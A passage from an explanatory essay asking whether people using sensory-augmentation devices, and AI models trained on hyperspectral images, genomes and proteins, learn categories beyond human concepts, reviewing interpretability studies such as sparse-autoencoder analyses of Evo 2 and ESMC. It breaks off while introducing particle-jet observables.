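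To test it, the researchers sat blindfolded people on a motorised chair in a dark room and altered the compass. The waterfall moved half as far around the head as it should have for some people and twice as far for others, so half a turn of the chair sounded like a quarter turn or a full turn. Before and after this training, the researchers switched the waterfall off, turned the chair through various angles and asked people to show on a pointer how far they had turned.

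The first experiment had 23 participants, including both authors, and the second had 15. In both, people trained with the halved signal came to underestimate their turns, and people trained with the doubled signal came to overestimate them. The second experiment varied the speed of the chair, so that counting seconds wouldn't help, and cut the training to 25 minutes. A simple line summarises the results:

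estimated turn = *s* · actual turn + constant

Before training, *s* was close to 1, so each extra degree of turn added about one degree to the estimate. At the next visit, usually within a week, *s* was still about 0.67 after the halved signal and 1.26 after the doubled one.

This result is the best reply so far to Deroy and Auvray, because nobody can be reading a code from a signal that is switched off. The training changed how far people felt they were turning, but people already have that feeling without any device, normally from the inner ear. The training didn't depend on north either, since a waterfall fixed in the south-east would presumably have worked just as well. So the experiment is strong evidence that an artificial signal can change perception, but it does very little to show that anyone gained a perception of north.

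Witzel and colleagues, who include Schumann and O'Regan, later looked for a "feel of north" outside the laboratory. Their device, the NaviEar, plays a bubbling sound that is loud in both ears when the wearer faces north and silent when the wearer faces south. Ten people, one of them an author, trained with it while walking around Paris, most of them for about five days. The team reasoned that anyone who perceived north would respond to the signal automatically, as people do to the direction of a voice. An automatic response wouldn't prove that they perceived north, since reading is automatic too, but the lack of one would be evidence that they didn't.

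People quickly learned to use the device but showed few signs of using it automatically. When the researchers shifted the signal so that "north" came from the east or west, trained users slowed down in one of two tasks, and their errors were not significantly larger in either. When asked whether the signal had gone wrong during a walk, they were right 55% of the time before training and 62% after, compared with 50% for guessing. The device helped them walk straighter while blindfolded, but no more after training than before. They seem to have gained a convenient tool within minutes and not much more in the following days. Five days may be too short, as the belt wearers' ratings were still rising after seven weeks.

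### New cues in the laboratory

Two recent experiments used quantities that people already perceive, which makes it easier to measure how closely a new signal behaves like a natural one.

Scheller, Aston and colleagues (2026), in *Learning new perceptual skills*, trained 78 people for about an hour to judge distance from the pitch of a sound. A higher note meant further away for half of them and nearer for the rest. Participants then saw two squares, one after the other, and judged whether the second was further away using the pitch, the size of the square, the slight difference between the two eyes' views, or a pair of these cues.

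The brain usually combines two familiar cues to the same thing, which makes the judgement more precise. If *σ* is the amount of random error in a judgement, the best possible result from cues A and B is

1/*σ*²(both) = 1/*σ*²(A) + 1/*σ*²(B)

Optimally combining two equally good cues cuts the error by about 29%. With two familiar cues, the group did about as well as the formula allows, and 52 of 70 people did better with both than with their better single cue. With the new sound and a familiar cue, only 31 of 63 people did better with both, and the group as a whole gained nothing. Chance could produce that split even if the sound were useless to everyone, but Scheller and colleagues retested people and found that the differences between them were reliable, so some people probably do combine a new cue with an old one after an hour, while others don't.

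In other ways, people used the new cue like a familiar one. They relied less on the familiar cue when the researchers made it noisier, and did worse when the sound contradicted what they had learned. But someone who just switched between the two cues could show the same pattern, so the fact that precision did not improve is more informative.

The other experiment, *A new audio cue to object weight resembles a naturalistic weight cue* (2025), used pitch to signal how heavy an object was. People soon used the pitch to adjust how much force they prepared to lift with. But the sound didn't affect perceived weight the way a natural cue such as size does. In the size–weight illusion, the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier because people expect it to be light. When the sound suggested a light object, people instead said the object was lighter.

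### A new concept or a new cue

Adults can learn a new cue for an old concept, sometimes within an hour. With the right signal, or years of practice, the cue can affect perception as well as reasoning. The evidence that an adult can gain a new perceptual *concept* is much weaker. It consists mainly of eight belt wearers' reports about space, and they mostly described a better grasp of where things are.

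Most promisingly, some wearers began to notice how objects lined up with north. Suppose a table in Berlin and a bench in Paris both run north to south. If the wearers really perceived this as something the two have in common, they might start confusing them in memory, as people confuse two red cars, even if nobody had asked them to pay attention to alignment. They would then be using the category in a new task, which would be much harder to explain as a habit of consulting the belt.

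Even then, north would be a human concept. People have had it for thousands of years, and speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, routinely use compass directions without a device where English speakers would use "left" and "right". North is convenient for experiments because a cheap sensor can detect it, but the electric colour that guides the elephantnose fish to its food would make a better test. Someone wearing a device that turned electric colour into touch would start with no everyday words for the groups it picks out, and researchers could see whether the wearer began to use those groups outside the training.

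## Models trained on hyperspectral images

An AI model can start with an unfamiliar signal, whereas people who wore the north-pointing belt already had a lifetime of human concepts. A hyperspectral image, for example, records the light from each point on the ground in hundreds of narrow wavelength bands, many of them in the infrared. NASA's airborne instrument AVIRIS measures 224 bands, each 10 nanometres wide, between 400 and 2,500 nanometres, according to Physics Today's *The many dimensions of Earth's landscapes*. Human vision ends at about 700 nanometres. A digital photograph has three numbers per pixel, and an image from a multispectral satellite such as Europe's Sentinel-2 has about a dozen, mostly from broader bands.

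A hyperspectral sensor can tell apart many surfaces that are metamers for people, meaning that they look the same colour but reflect different spectra. But its 224 numbers contain far fewer than 224 independent pieces of information.

### Many bands, fewer dimensions

Neighbouring bands usually give similar readings, because the amount of light most materials reflect changes smoothly with wavelength. Where water or a mineral absorbs light, the dip usually covers several bands. A shadow darkens all the bands together.

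Mixing adds to the overlap. A satellite pixel can be 30 metres across, so it often covers several materials. If a scene contains only leaves, soil and deep shade, the reflectance of each pixel at wavelength λ is roughly

*R*(λ) = *a* · leaf(λ) + *b* · soil(λ) + *c* · shade(λ)

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the shares of the pixel that each one covers. The shares add up to 1, so anyone who knows the three basic spectra needs only two numbers to work out all 224. The number of independent variables needed to describe a set of data is its intrinsic dimensionality. For an ordinary colour photograph it is at most three.

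Thompson, Boardman and colleagues (2017) estimated spectral dimensionality across California in *A large airborne survey of Earth's visible-infrared spectral dimensionality*. They analysed nearly three billion spectra, according to Physics Today's *California's many colors analyzed from the air*, and found high diversity that varied with land cover. The estimate also depends on how much faint variation a researcher counts as noise. Green and Boardman, who worked on AVIRIS data, describe a recurring debate in which one side holds that every image contains more than 224 materials, so the dimensionality is always 224. Over the narrower range that mantis shrimp see, the estimate was about four.

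AlphaEarth Foundations, a model from Google DeepMind, describes each small patch of land with 64 numbers. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (2026) estimates that around a typical place in the continental United States, these numbers vary in only about ten independent ways. So a model with hundreds of input bands may have only a modest number of distinctions to build categories from. Small variations could still be important, since a rare mineral hardly affects the overall variation in an image but may be the only thing a geologist wants to find.

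### Human concepts for invisible light

People have been naming patterns in invisible light for decades. A healthy leaf absorbs most red light, which it uses for photosynthesis, and reflects much of the near-infrared (NIR). Its reflectance therefore climbs steeply just beyond 700 nanometres, a rise that researchers call the red edge. The most widely used vegetation index, NDVI, measures the contrast:

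NDVI = (NIR − red) / (NIR + red)

A leaf might reflect 50% of near-infrared light and 5% of red, and bare soil 30% and 25%. Then

leaf: (0.50 − 0.05) / (0.50 + 0.05) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

soil: (0.30 − 0.25) / (0.30 + 0.25) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 0.09

The two bands add up to 0.55 for both surfaces, so you couldn't tell leaf from soil by total brightness. You can with the index, and a shadow that halved both bands would leave it unchanged, much as the electric colour an elephantnose fish senses stays the same when its prey is further away. Geologists can similarly map kaolinite, a common clay, by looking for the dip in reflected light near 2,200 nanometres, where it absorbs infrared.

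A model may rediscover these concepts. *SpecTf* (2025) describes a cloud detector that works on spectra from EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station. Its attention weights, which indicate how much it relies on each band, peaked at wavelengths a spectroscopist might well have chosen, where water vapour, oxygen and carbon dioxide absorb light.

Rankings of bands are easy to overinterpret, though. Neighbouring bands are so similar that two equally accurate models can rely on different ones. *Illusion of Explainability* (2026) warns that a ranking describes the solution one model found, and doesn't establish which bands the task requires. The method used to calculate importance can also distort the ranking. *Turning spectra into images improves plant trait retrieval with 2D-CNNs* (2026) gives the example of a network that rescales each input by its highest and lowest values.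 A standard calculation then concentrates importance on the few bands that set the scale, which could be mistaken for a discovery about plants.

### How the models learn

Some hyperspectral models learn by filling in hidden parts of their input, as many foundation models do. *Towards Scalable Foundation Model for Multi-modal and Hyperspectral Geospatial Data* (2025) hides some patches of ground and, separately, some entire bands. The model reconstructs the image, and training reduces the squared error on the hidden parts. However, because bands are correlated, a model can often take the shortcut of predicting a missing band from its neighbours.

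Ait Ali Braham, Banze and colleagues (2026), in *SpectralEarth-FM*, avoided this by training their model to predict representations instead of pixels. They collected images of about two million places from three hyperspectral instruments, plus ordinary satellite images, radar and surface temperatures. Training goes like this:

1. The model divides the hyperspectral bands into groups of neighbours, compares the groups, and merges them into one list of numbers for each patch of ground.
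2. It merges these lists with those from whichever other sensors are available.
3. One copy of the network, the teacher, receives large views of a place, each from four types of data. Another copy, the student, also receives small views from a single sensor.
4. The student adjusts its weights until its output for every view matches the teacher's. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.
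5. An extra term in the training objective stops both copies from giving the same answer for every place, which would otherwise be an easy way to match.

The training objective rewards features that stay the same across sensors and views. This should favour properties of the ground over quirks of a particular instrument, but it could also make the model less likely to keep information that only the hyperspectral sensor detects.

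AlphaEarth and Tessera, another recent model, learn from multispectral and radar images. AlphaEarth condenses a year of observations into its 64 numbers. Its developers trained it to reconstruct many kinds of data from these numbers, including elevation, climate and maps of labelled land cover, and to match the numbers to text. Tessera produces 128 numbers from the history of a single pixel. It learns without labels, by being trained to produce similar numbers from two random selections of dates in the same year.

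Human categories went directly into AlphaEarth, and they can enter other models less obviously. Ait Ali Braham and colleagues used AlphaEarth's output to decide which places were overrepresented in their training data. *HyperSAM* (2026) describes a hyperspectral model built on a frozen copy of SAM3, which learned to outline objects in ordinary photographs.

The extra bands don't always help much with human categories. Ait Ali Braham and colleagues scored crop maps of the United States by how well they overlapped with the true areas. Maps made from hyperspectral images scored 70.8 out of 100, and those made from Sentinel-2 images scored 70.7. The scores were close partly because Sentinel-2 images are sharper and include a few red-edge bands. Fine spectral detail mattered more for minerals, where the score was 77.2 with the full EMIT spectra and 70.4 when the researchers averaged them into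 Sentinel-2's broad bands.

### What researchers have found inside

Most studies of these models' internals look at AlphaEarth and Tessera, because anyone can download their output. In *What on Earth is AlphaEarth?*, Benavides-Martínez, Arias and colleagues (2026) trained more than 130,000 small classifiers, each to separate one of 11 land-cover classes from the rest. They looked for the smallest set of AlphaEarth's 64 numbers that would work almost as well as the full set. Two numbers were enough to identify water, while shrubland took 12. In total, 43 of the 64 numbers were useful for at least one class.

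Some numbers were useful for identifying classes that people would rarely group together. One was useful for both mangroves and moss or lichen, and Benavides-Martínez and colleagues suggest that it represents plants in extreme conditions. But a number can also help to identify two classes because it is high for one and low for the other. *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface* (Young and Keshav, 2026) reports such a case in Tessera. On one tile in Iowa, the pixels with the highest values of one number were mostly developed land, and those with the lowest were 93% corn.

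The 21 unexplained numbers aren't necessarily alien either, because people also map things other than land cover. Van der Plas, Bakermans and Athanasiadis (2026), in *NeurEO*, compared AlphaEarth's numbers with elevation and nine types of land cover at 100 sites in the United Kingdom. These ten quantities explained 46% of the variation in the numbers, or 60% after the researchers recombined the numbers to match the quantities better. One of the numbers took opposite values on the northern and southern edges of woods. No land-cover map has a class for that, but "north edge of a wood" is a short combination of human concepts, and the cause may just be shade.

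Sparse autoencoders can search a model's representation without a list of classes. Young and Keshav fitted them to Tessera's 128-number representation, using 1,024 latents, and picked out those that were active over burned land after a fire but not before. They found 32 such latents for California's 2021 Dixie Fire. Removing them from the representation lowered a linear probe's accuracy at detecting burned land by 19 percentage points, while removing 32 random latents made no measurable difference. They repeated the search for other disturbances, including logging and landslides, on six continents. Using the latents they chose, they correctly dated 85% of the remaining disturbances, and these latents did better than random sets everywhere they were tested.

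Storms, bark beetles and loggers all remove the forest canopy abruptly, and Tessera's latents did not separate these causes, though the difference matters a great deal to foresters. The latents group events by what happened to the surface, which is what the satellite can detect. The grouping is still easy to describe as "sudden loss of tree cover".

The two models also pick up different features, although they learned from largely the same satellite observations. Small fires in the south-eastern United States, where the undergrowth recovers within a year, stand out in Tessera but barely show up in AlphaEarth. AlphaEarth separates corn from soy more than twice as widely as Tessera does. Young and Keshav suspect that the training objectives explain this, because Tessera is trained to describe one particular year, while AlphaEarth also draws on neighbouring times. This fits the idea that a learner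 keeps the differences that serve its objective, but with only two models to compare, other differences between them could be responsible.

In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) compared 672 latents from AlphaEarth with 20 groups of human concepts, such as water and cropland, and 80% of the latents matched none of them. This isn't enough to show that AlphaEarth has hundreds of non-human concepts, because an autoencoder whose second half consisted of fixed random numbers gave a similar result. In that autoencoder, 89% of latents matched at most one group, compared with 88% in the trained one.

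The scoring explains why. A latent counted as a match if it scored at least 0.65 at separating a group's pixels from others, where guessing scores 0.5. If a latent is on for a share *p* of the group and never on elsewhere, then

score = 0.5 + *p* / 2

so it must be on for at least 30% of the group. The average latent was on for only 1.6% of all pixels. A perfect detector of olive groves in one region would therefore fail to match "cropland", even though people have a perfectly good name for it. Benson and colleagues did find latents that seemed to divide woodland into tropical, dry and northern types, but random compact divisions of the forest matched climate maps about as well.

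Studies of hyperspectral representations are rarer. *Self-supervised Learning for Hyperspectral Images of Trees* (2025) clustered trees both by a model's representation and directly by vegetation indices, and about 84% of the trees fell into matching clusters. The other 16% might reflect a real difference that the indices don't capture, or only the instability of clustering. Repeating the clustering from different random starts would help distinguish between these explanations.

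No published study seems to have tested a hyperspectral foundation model for categories outside human schemes, and Ait Ali Braham and colleagues leave the question of how their model encodes its data to future work. A convincing test could go as follows:

1. Train the same model several times without labels, fit a sparse autoencoder to each, and keep only latents that recur and that affect the model's predictions.
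2. Try to predict each latent from quantities people already use, including mineral maps, vegetation indices, elevation, climate, season and known faults of the sensor. Discard any latent that two or three of these can account for.
3. Look for the physical cause of the rest. *PiCo* (2026) offers a way to do this with simulated satellite images of forests, in which researchers can change one property of the leaves or canopy and see how a model's representation moves. Its seven physical concepts were enough to keep 70% to 94% of three models' accuracy at classifying forests and tree species.
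4. Use what remains for a new task, such as predicting soil fungi on another continent, preferably with a different sensor.

A latent that passed the second step would be a good candidate for a non-human category. If it also helped in the fourth step, it would be a candidate for a non-human concept.

### Colour categories in a network trained on photographs

Another approach is to look for borders between categories without deciding in advance where they should be. De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) did this for colour in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*. Their network had learned to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in ordinary photographs but had not been trained to name colours.

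The researchers froze the network, replaced its output layer, and trained the new layer to sort images of a coloured word into four to nine classes, each using only a narrow band of hues. They then showed the network every hue and noted where its answer changed. They repeated this 900 times, shifting the training bands a little around the colour circle.

The borders mostly stayed in place when the training bands moved, although they should have moved too if the network represented hue as a smooth continuum. They divided the circle into about seven categories. Ten people did a similar matching task on an iPad, and their borders were close to the network's. Both the people and the network had narrow categories between red and yellow and a broad one for green. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) notes that human colour categories also overlap and have fuzzy edges, which a test that gives each hue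 a single label can easily miss.

These categories could have come from the photographs or from the task. De Vries and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same photographs to tell natural scenes from artificial ones. It showed some stable borders, but they no longer divided the colours as people do, so the task matters. The photographs probably matter too, since clustering their colours partly explained the original borders. People had taken the photographs, with cameras designed for human eyes, and had also chosen the names of the objects.

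To run the test on a hyperspectral model, researchers would need a replacement for the colour circle. They could simulate a series of surfaces that change gradually in the infrared but look identical to people. They would then freeze the model, train new output layers on narrow stretches of the series, shift the stretches, and see whether any borders stay in the same place. They should repeat the test with the raw spectra and with an untrained network, because a sudden change in the input could produce a stable border without any learning.

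Human labels could bias the result at several points. A model trained on land-cover maps might put borders where the mapmakers did, and researchers might choose a series that runs between two minerals they already know. If they then counted only the borders that matched a map, they would discard the unmapped borders they were looking for. Based on the work with the scene-sorting network, researchers could measure the first bias by training two copies of a hyperspectral model on the same images, one with land-cover labels and one without, and comparing where their borders fall.

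## Models trained on genomes and proteins

People can see the ground that a hyperspectral sensor records, but no animal, humans included, can perceive a DNA sequence. An animal's cells read stretches of its DNA, but no sense organ transmits the sequence to the brain. Sequencing machines turn the sequence into a string of the letters A, C, G and T, one for each nucleotide (the chemical unit of DNA). *Interpreting Evo 2*, a 2025 post by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, notes that even experts struggle to read this string directly.

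A model trained on DNA may still learn familiar categories, because cells also divide DNA into categories. A cell cuts some stretches out of its working copy of a gene and treats certain groups of letters as the gene's end. Biologists took many of their concepts from studying these processes. If a model needs the cell's categories to predict DNA, it will probably share many of them with biologists.

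### Predicting the next letter

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), published in Nature, describes a foundation model from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, and its partners. Evo 2 learned from about 9 trillion base pairs (in effect, letters) of DNA from all domains of life, and it can take up to a million letters into account at once. At each position it gives a probability *p* to each possible next letter, and training makes

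−log *p*(the letter that actually comes next)

as small as possible on average. Blind guessing would give each of the four letters 25%, so to do better the model has to use patterns in the sequence.

Genes contain one such pattern. A cell reads the coding part of a gene in groups of three letters, called codons, and the third letter often makes no difference to the resulting protein. In a preprint of the same paper, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues changed single letters near the start of thousands of genes and measured how much each change lowered the probability Evo 2 assigned to the sequence. Changes to the codon that starts a gene had a strong effect. Beyond that codon, the effect followed a repeating three-letter pattern, with changes to the third letter mattering less. The training data had no labels showing where genes were.

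Knowing which organism the DNA comes from also helps, because not all organisms mark the end of a gene in the same way. Most use three different codons, but some ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms, use only one of them. Evo 2 distinguished the two systems, but it needed 4,000 to 8,000 letters of surrounding DNA to identify the ciliate one.

### What the latents respond to

Goodfire and Arc trained a sparse autoencoder on one of Evo 2's later layers. To find latents for a concept, they looked for ones that were active more often in DNA containing examples of it.

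Several latents correspond to parts of a gene. In animals and plants, the coding stretches of a gene, called exons, usually alternate with introns, which the cell removes before it makes the protein. One latent was active in coding regions, another in introns, a third on the first letters of an exon and a fourth on its last letter. These latents also marked the exons and introns of the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in Evo 2's training data. This was a fairly easy test, because mammoth genes are much like those of other mammals. The latent for coding regions was also active in the genes of bacteria, which is more impressive.

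Other latents matched binding sites, the short sequences where certain proteins attach to DNA and raise or lower the activity of genes. Some responded to DNA that codes for helices and sheets, two common shapes in folded proteins. One responded to frameshifts, mutations that add or remove letters and so change how every later codon is read.

Another latent responded both to prophages, viral DNA inside a bacterium's genome, and to CRISPR spacers, short pieces of DNA that bacteria keep from past infections. This category is fairly abstract, because a prophage can be thousands of times longer than a spacer and has a very different function. The latent stayed active when the researchers scrambled the spacers' letters. Brixi and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and hasn't just memorised viral sequences. But the scrambled letters don't come from any virus, so in that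 test the latent was responding to a place where viral DNA normally goes, much as Uexküll's tick responded to a warm membrane.

Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested this latent on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 known prophages. The latent picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in unrelated places. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.636. A small classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad, a conventional tool, scored about 0.79. "Prophage" is a reasonable but rough name for the latent.

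### Scoring a match

To decide whether a latent deserves a name, researchers usually compare it with an annotation, a record of where biologists have found a given thing in a sequence. They note where the latent is active and calculate two numbers. Precision is the share of the latent's active positions that fall inside the annotation, and recall is the share of annotated positions where the latent is active. The F1 score combines them:

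F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a stretch of DNA has 1,000 letters in introns, and a latent is active on 800 letters, 600 of them in introns. The latent's precision is 600/800 = 0.75, its recall is 600/1,000 = 0.6, and its F1 is 0.9/1.35, or about 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match.

*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used scores like this to test Evo 2 on 55 concepts from human genome annotations. Latents did better than the model's raw activations on 42 of them, and 26 of those scored above 0.7. Latents captured the other 29 of the 55 only loosely, or no better than the raw activations did. Evo 2 may not encode some of these, others may be spread over several latents, and some annotations may be imprecise. The autoencoder is probably responsible for part of the shortfall,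 because training it on longer stretches of DNA from a mixture of species improved the results without any change to Evo 2.

The latents that match no known concept are harder to explain. According to *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026), Goodfire's autoencoder turns 4,096 activations into 32,768 latents, far more than 55 concepts could account for. Even a longer list of concepts leaves many latents unmatched. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) checked 82,525 latents from Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, against five biological databases. Only 52.4% had a significant link to anything listed.

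As with AlphaEarth, many unmatched latents may be narrow versions of familiar concepts. A latent active in a tenth of all introns and nowhere else has perfect precision but a recall of 0.1, so its F1 is only 0.18. Others may reflect biology that nobody has catalogued yet. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that by 2025 the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database, which collects short functional patterns in proteins, held only about 350, because finding each one takes extensive laboratory work. Some latents will be by-products of the autoencoder, which researchers can check for with a randomised control. The remaining latents might include non-human concepts.

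Matches can also mislead, because among 32,768 latents a few will line up with almost any annotation by chance. The biosecurity researchers used the same data to pick their latents and to display them, so they describe the matches only as candidate associations.

### The tree of life in Evo 2

Some of what Evo 2 encodes may not fit into separate latents. In *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), Goodfire researchers tested whether the model's representation reflects how closely species are related. They took more than 2,400 species of bacteria from a database that uses mutations in 120 genes to estimate the evolutionary distance between any two species. For each species, they ran random 4,000-letter stretches of DNA, covering about 5% of the genome, through Evo 2 and averaged the activations from the second half of each stretch. This gave one point per species in a space with thousands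 of dimensions.

The points lie near a curved surface. To measure distances along it, the researchers linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours, using the angle between two points *x* and *y* as the length of a link:

angle = arccos( *x* · *y* / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖) )

They then added up the angles along the shortest chain of links between two species, as a hiker might add up the legs of a walk around a hill instead of measuring straight through it. The totals rose in line with evolutionary distance, except at the largest distances. Nearly all of the largest distances involved a single order of bacteria that has no cell walls and very small genomes.

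The researchers also trained a projection from the full space to a flat, ten-dimensional one, so that distances there would match evolutionary distances. The correlation between the two kinds of distance was 0.98, and about 0.9 for whole branches of the tree that they had left out of the training.

A simpler explanation may be that Evo 2 tracks the composition of DNA, which tends to be similar in related species. Suppose that G and C make up 40% of the letters in one species' DNA, 42% in its close relative's and 60% in a distant one's. A model that computed only this percentage would put the first two close together and the third far away, so its distances would seem to reflect ancestry. Goodfire sampled random stretches so that species wouldn't look alike just because they shared a particular gene, but this doesn't remove patterns that run through the whole genome. Goodfire's own results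 support the simpler explanation, since counts of short runs of up to four letters predicted a species' position in the ten-dimensional space with a correlation of about 0.9.

Researchers could test how well those counts reproduce the evolutionary distances without Evo 2. They could also build a tree from the model's representation and check whether it branches in the right places, which is harder to get right than overall distance. To find out whether the model uses the surface, they could shift its activations from one species towards another and see whether its predictions change to match the second species. These tests would show whether "tree of life" describes what Evo 2 computes or only something that correlates with it. Neither answer would reveal an alien concept, because ancestry and composition are both human concepts.

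### Sixteen thousand labels

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common types, so a model can read it as a string of letters too. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a protein model, and found up to 2,548 latents per layer that correlated strongly with up to 143 known biological concepts. As in the studies of Evo 2, many other latents did not correlate strongly with any of these concepts.

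Researchers at the nonprofit Biohub trained their model, ESMC, on 2.8 billion protein sequences by having it fill in hidden amino acids. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an autoencoder with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at each amino acid, and report that a team of GPT-5 agents labelled every latent. They list 3,096 latents for structural motifs, 2,984 for binding sites of small molecules and 1,189 for catalysis. The eleven categories they name add up to 16,113 latents, which leaves 271, less than 2%, for everything else.

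The procedure used to describe ESMC's latents could hardly have found non-human concepts, so its results don't show that ESMC has almost none. According to Yoo's slides on *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, agents looked at the proteins that activated a latent most strongly and at what biologists had recorded about them. They then proposed a description, tested it on other proteins and revised it. The proteins came from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins that people have already studied. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* says that the agents map each feature "onto known biology from protein databases". A latent that responds mainly to unstudied proteins would therefore get its description from whichever studied ones happened to activate it.

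If a latent matched no human concept, the most such a system could show is that its description failed the test. But a description could also fail because the latent is noisy or because GPT-5 missed something obvious. Passing isn't conclusive either, since a long enough description can fit almost anything. So it would be useful to limit the agents to five words, then 20, then 100, and see how well each description predicts the latent's activation on new proteins. A latent that recurs between training runs but takes 100 words to describe would be much more interesting than one described perfectly by "binds zinc".

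Researchers also partly choose the number of latents, so an autoencoder's latents are not the true list of ESMC's concepts. Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a small autoencoder with one latent for all metal-binding sites, where a larger one might have separate latents for zinc fingers, iron–sulphur clusters and calcium-binding loops.

ESMC's latents seem useful beyond the examples that gave them their names. Hu and colleagues used them to sort enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions, into seven broad classes. They left out one subclass at a time, trained a linear classifier on the rest and used it to predict the broad class of the missing enzymes. It was right 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a classifier that used three-letter fragments of the sequence and 14.3% for guessing. Something in the representation carries over to unfamiliar enzymes,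 which is part of what makes a category a concept, although humans defined the classes used in this test.

In *SAE-RNA*, Kim and Nam (2026) are more cautious about such labels for RNA, the molecule that carries copies of genes and does many other jobs in the cell. They also used GPT-5 to name latents, and got names such as "A-rich hairpin loop". But they say their study doesn't establish that the latents are definite biological concepts, and that the most reliable interpretations come from comparison with "already known" annotations. Without those annotations, they find it hard to tell whether a latent reflects a meaningful pattern, something correlated with one, or noise.

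### Why the search keeps finding human concepts

Matching latents to annotations, like linear probing, can't show whether a model has learned regularities that biologists haven't named. For example, two models could each have 10,000 latents, of which 2,000 match known biology. The other 8,000 could be noise in the first model and real, unnamed regularities in the second. A researcher who starts with a list of annotations and reports the best latent for each would publish the same results for both models.

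Sal Candido, the first author of the ESMC preprint, makes a similar point in *Behind the Model*, an interview published by the biotechnology software company Benchling. He calls ESMC an "alien intelligence". He says the paper concentrates on agreement with existing knowledge "for obvious reasons", but that such models have probably also learned things scientists don't know yet. That is a guess, though a reasonable one for a model trained on billions of proteins, most of which nobody has studied.

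Autoencoders may also miss a feature because of the form in which the model represents it. *Weird features in protein LLMs* compared the activations of a small version of ESMC at every pair of positions along a protein. In a long helix, every seventh amino acid had a similar representation. A helix makes two turns in about seven amino acids, so the model seems to represent it as a repeating pattern rather than a single quantity that is on or off. Like the mustached bat's code for distance, this is a strange representation of something ordinary. An autoencoder would break the pattern into several latents, each of which might look meaningless by itself.

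Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts. They accept that these autoencoders have done badly at detecting concepts chosen in advance. In one evaluation with 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, a classifier using the autoencoder's latents did no better than one using the model's own activations. But they argue that discovery is a different task, because the concept isn't known at the start. For example, a researcher might use an autoencoder to find possible reasons why people click on a headline.

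However, they call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have said beforehand that it would answer the question, so even a concept everyone understands, such as "surprise", can qualify. They also define concepts by descriptions in ordinary language, so a latent that nobody could describe wouldn't count as a discovery. Their argument is a good reason to use autoencoders to find unexpected connections between human concepts. To find non-human concepts, researchers would need to keep the latents that predict something important but are hard to describe. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) do something like this with protein models in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, where they treat predictive latents with no known function as possible signs of unknown mechanisms.

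### Discoveries so far

In 2025, MIT News quoted Gujral, who had trained autoencoders on protein models, as saying that people could learn new biology this way "when the models get a lot more powerful". The best example since then is TMEM65, a protein of previously unknown function that is linked to disease of the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. According to Candido, Biohub's map of 6.8 billion proteins, which groups them by their latents, showed that TMEM65 resembled proteins that carry ions across membranes. Experiments have confirmed that it exchanges sodium for calcium. Candido doesn't say whether anyone made the prediction before the experiments, so it's hard to know how much the model contributed to the discovery. Either way, biologists learned that TMEM65 is an ion exchanger, a concept they already had.

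The prophage benchmark produced a similar result. Evo 2 and other genomic models flagged 305 regions that were missing from the official annotations. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed them by hand and judged 22 to be likely viral DNA. These would be new examples of a known category, and no one has yet tested them in a laboratory.

No latent from a genome or protein model has yet led to a confirmed concept that biologists lacked. But biologists can look for one unusually directly, because they can make new DNA and proteins to order. Suppose a latent keeps appearing in new training runs and nobody can describe it briefly. Researchers could make one set of proteins in which it is strongly active and another in which it isn't, matched as closely as possible in every known respect, and put both into cells. If the first set shared some behaviour that existing annotations didn't predict, the latent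 would correspond to a real category that people had missed. If it also predicted how unrelated proteins behave in another species, there would be some reason to call it a concept.

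## Models trained on particle detector data

Particle physicists can write down thousands of possible concepts as formulas, then search the list for one that matches what a model has learned. Biologists who can't name a latent can instead make new proteins and see what they do.

### Jets and jet observables

At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, protons collide at almost the speed of light. When a quark or gluon (the particle that binds quarks together) flies out of a collision, it turns almost at once into a narrow spray of other particles, called a jet. Heavier particles such as the W boson can decay into quarks, which also produce jets. Detectors called calorimeters, placed around the collision point, absorb most of the particles and record how much energy lands in each of many small cells. Physicists then try to work out what produced each jet, which is called tagging.

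A jet observable is a single number computed from the particles or cells in a jet. The simplest is the number of particles. Another is the jet's mass, which depends on the particles' energies and the angles between them. Jets produced by W bosons have masses that cluster around 80.4 GeV, the mass of the W boson. (A GeV is a unit of energy or mass, and a proton has a mass of about 0.94 GeV.) Other observables measure a jet's width or how closely it resembles two narrow streams, called prongs. A W boson that decays into two quarks usually produces two prongs, while a single quark or gluon usually produces one.

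Physicists invented most of these observables one at a time. Komiske, Metodiev and Thaler (2017), in *Energy flow polynomials*, introduced a systematic family. Each polynomial corresponds to a small diagram of dots and lines. A dot stands for a particle and contributes its share *z* of the jet's energy, and a line between two dots contributes the angle *θ* between those particles. To get the observable, you multiply these together and add up the results for every possible choice of particles. Two dots joined by one line give

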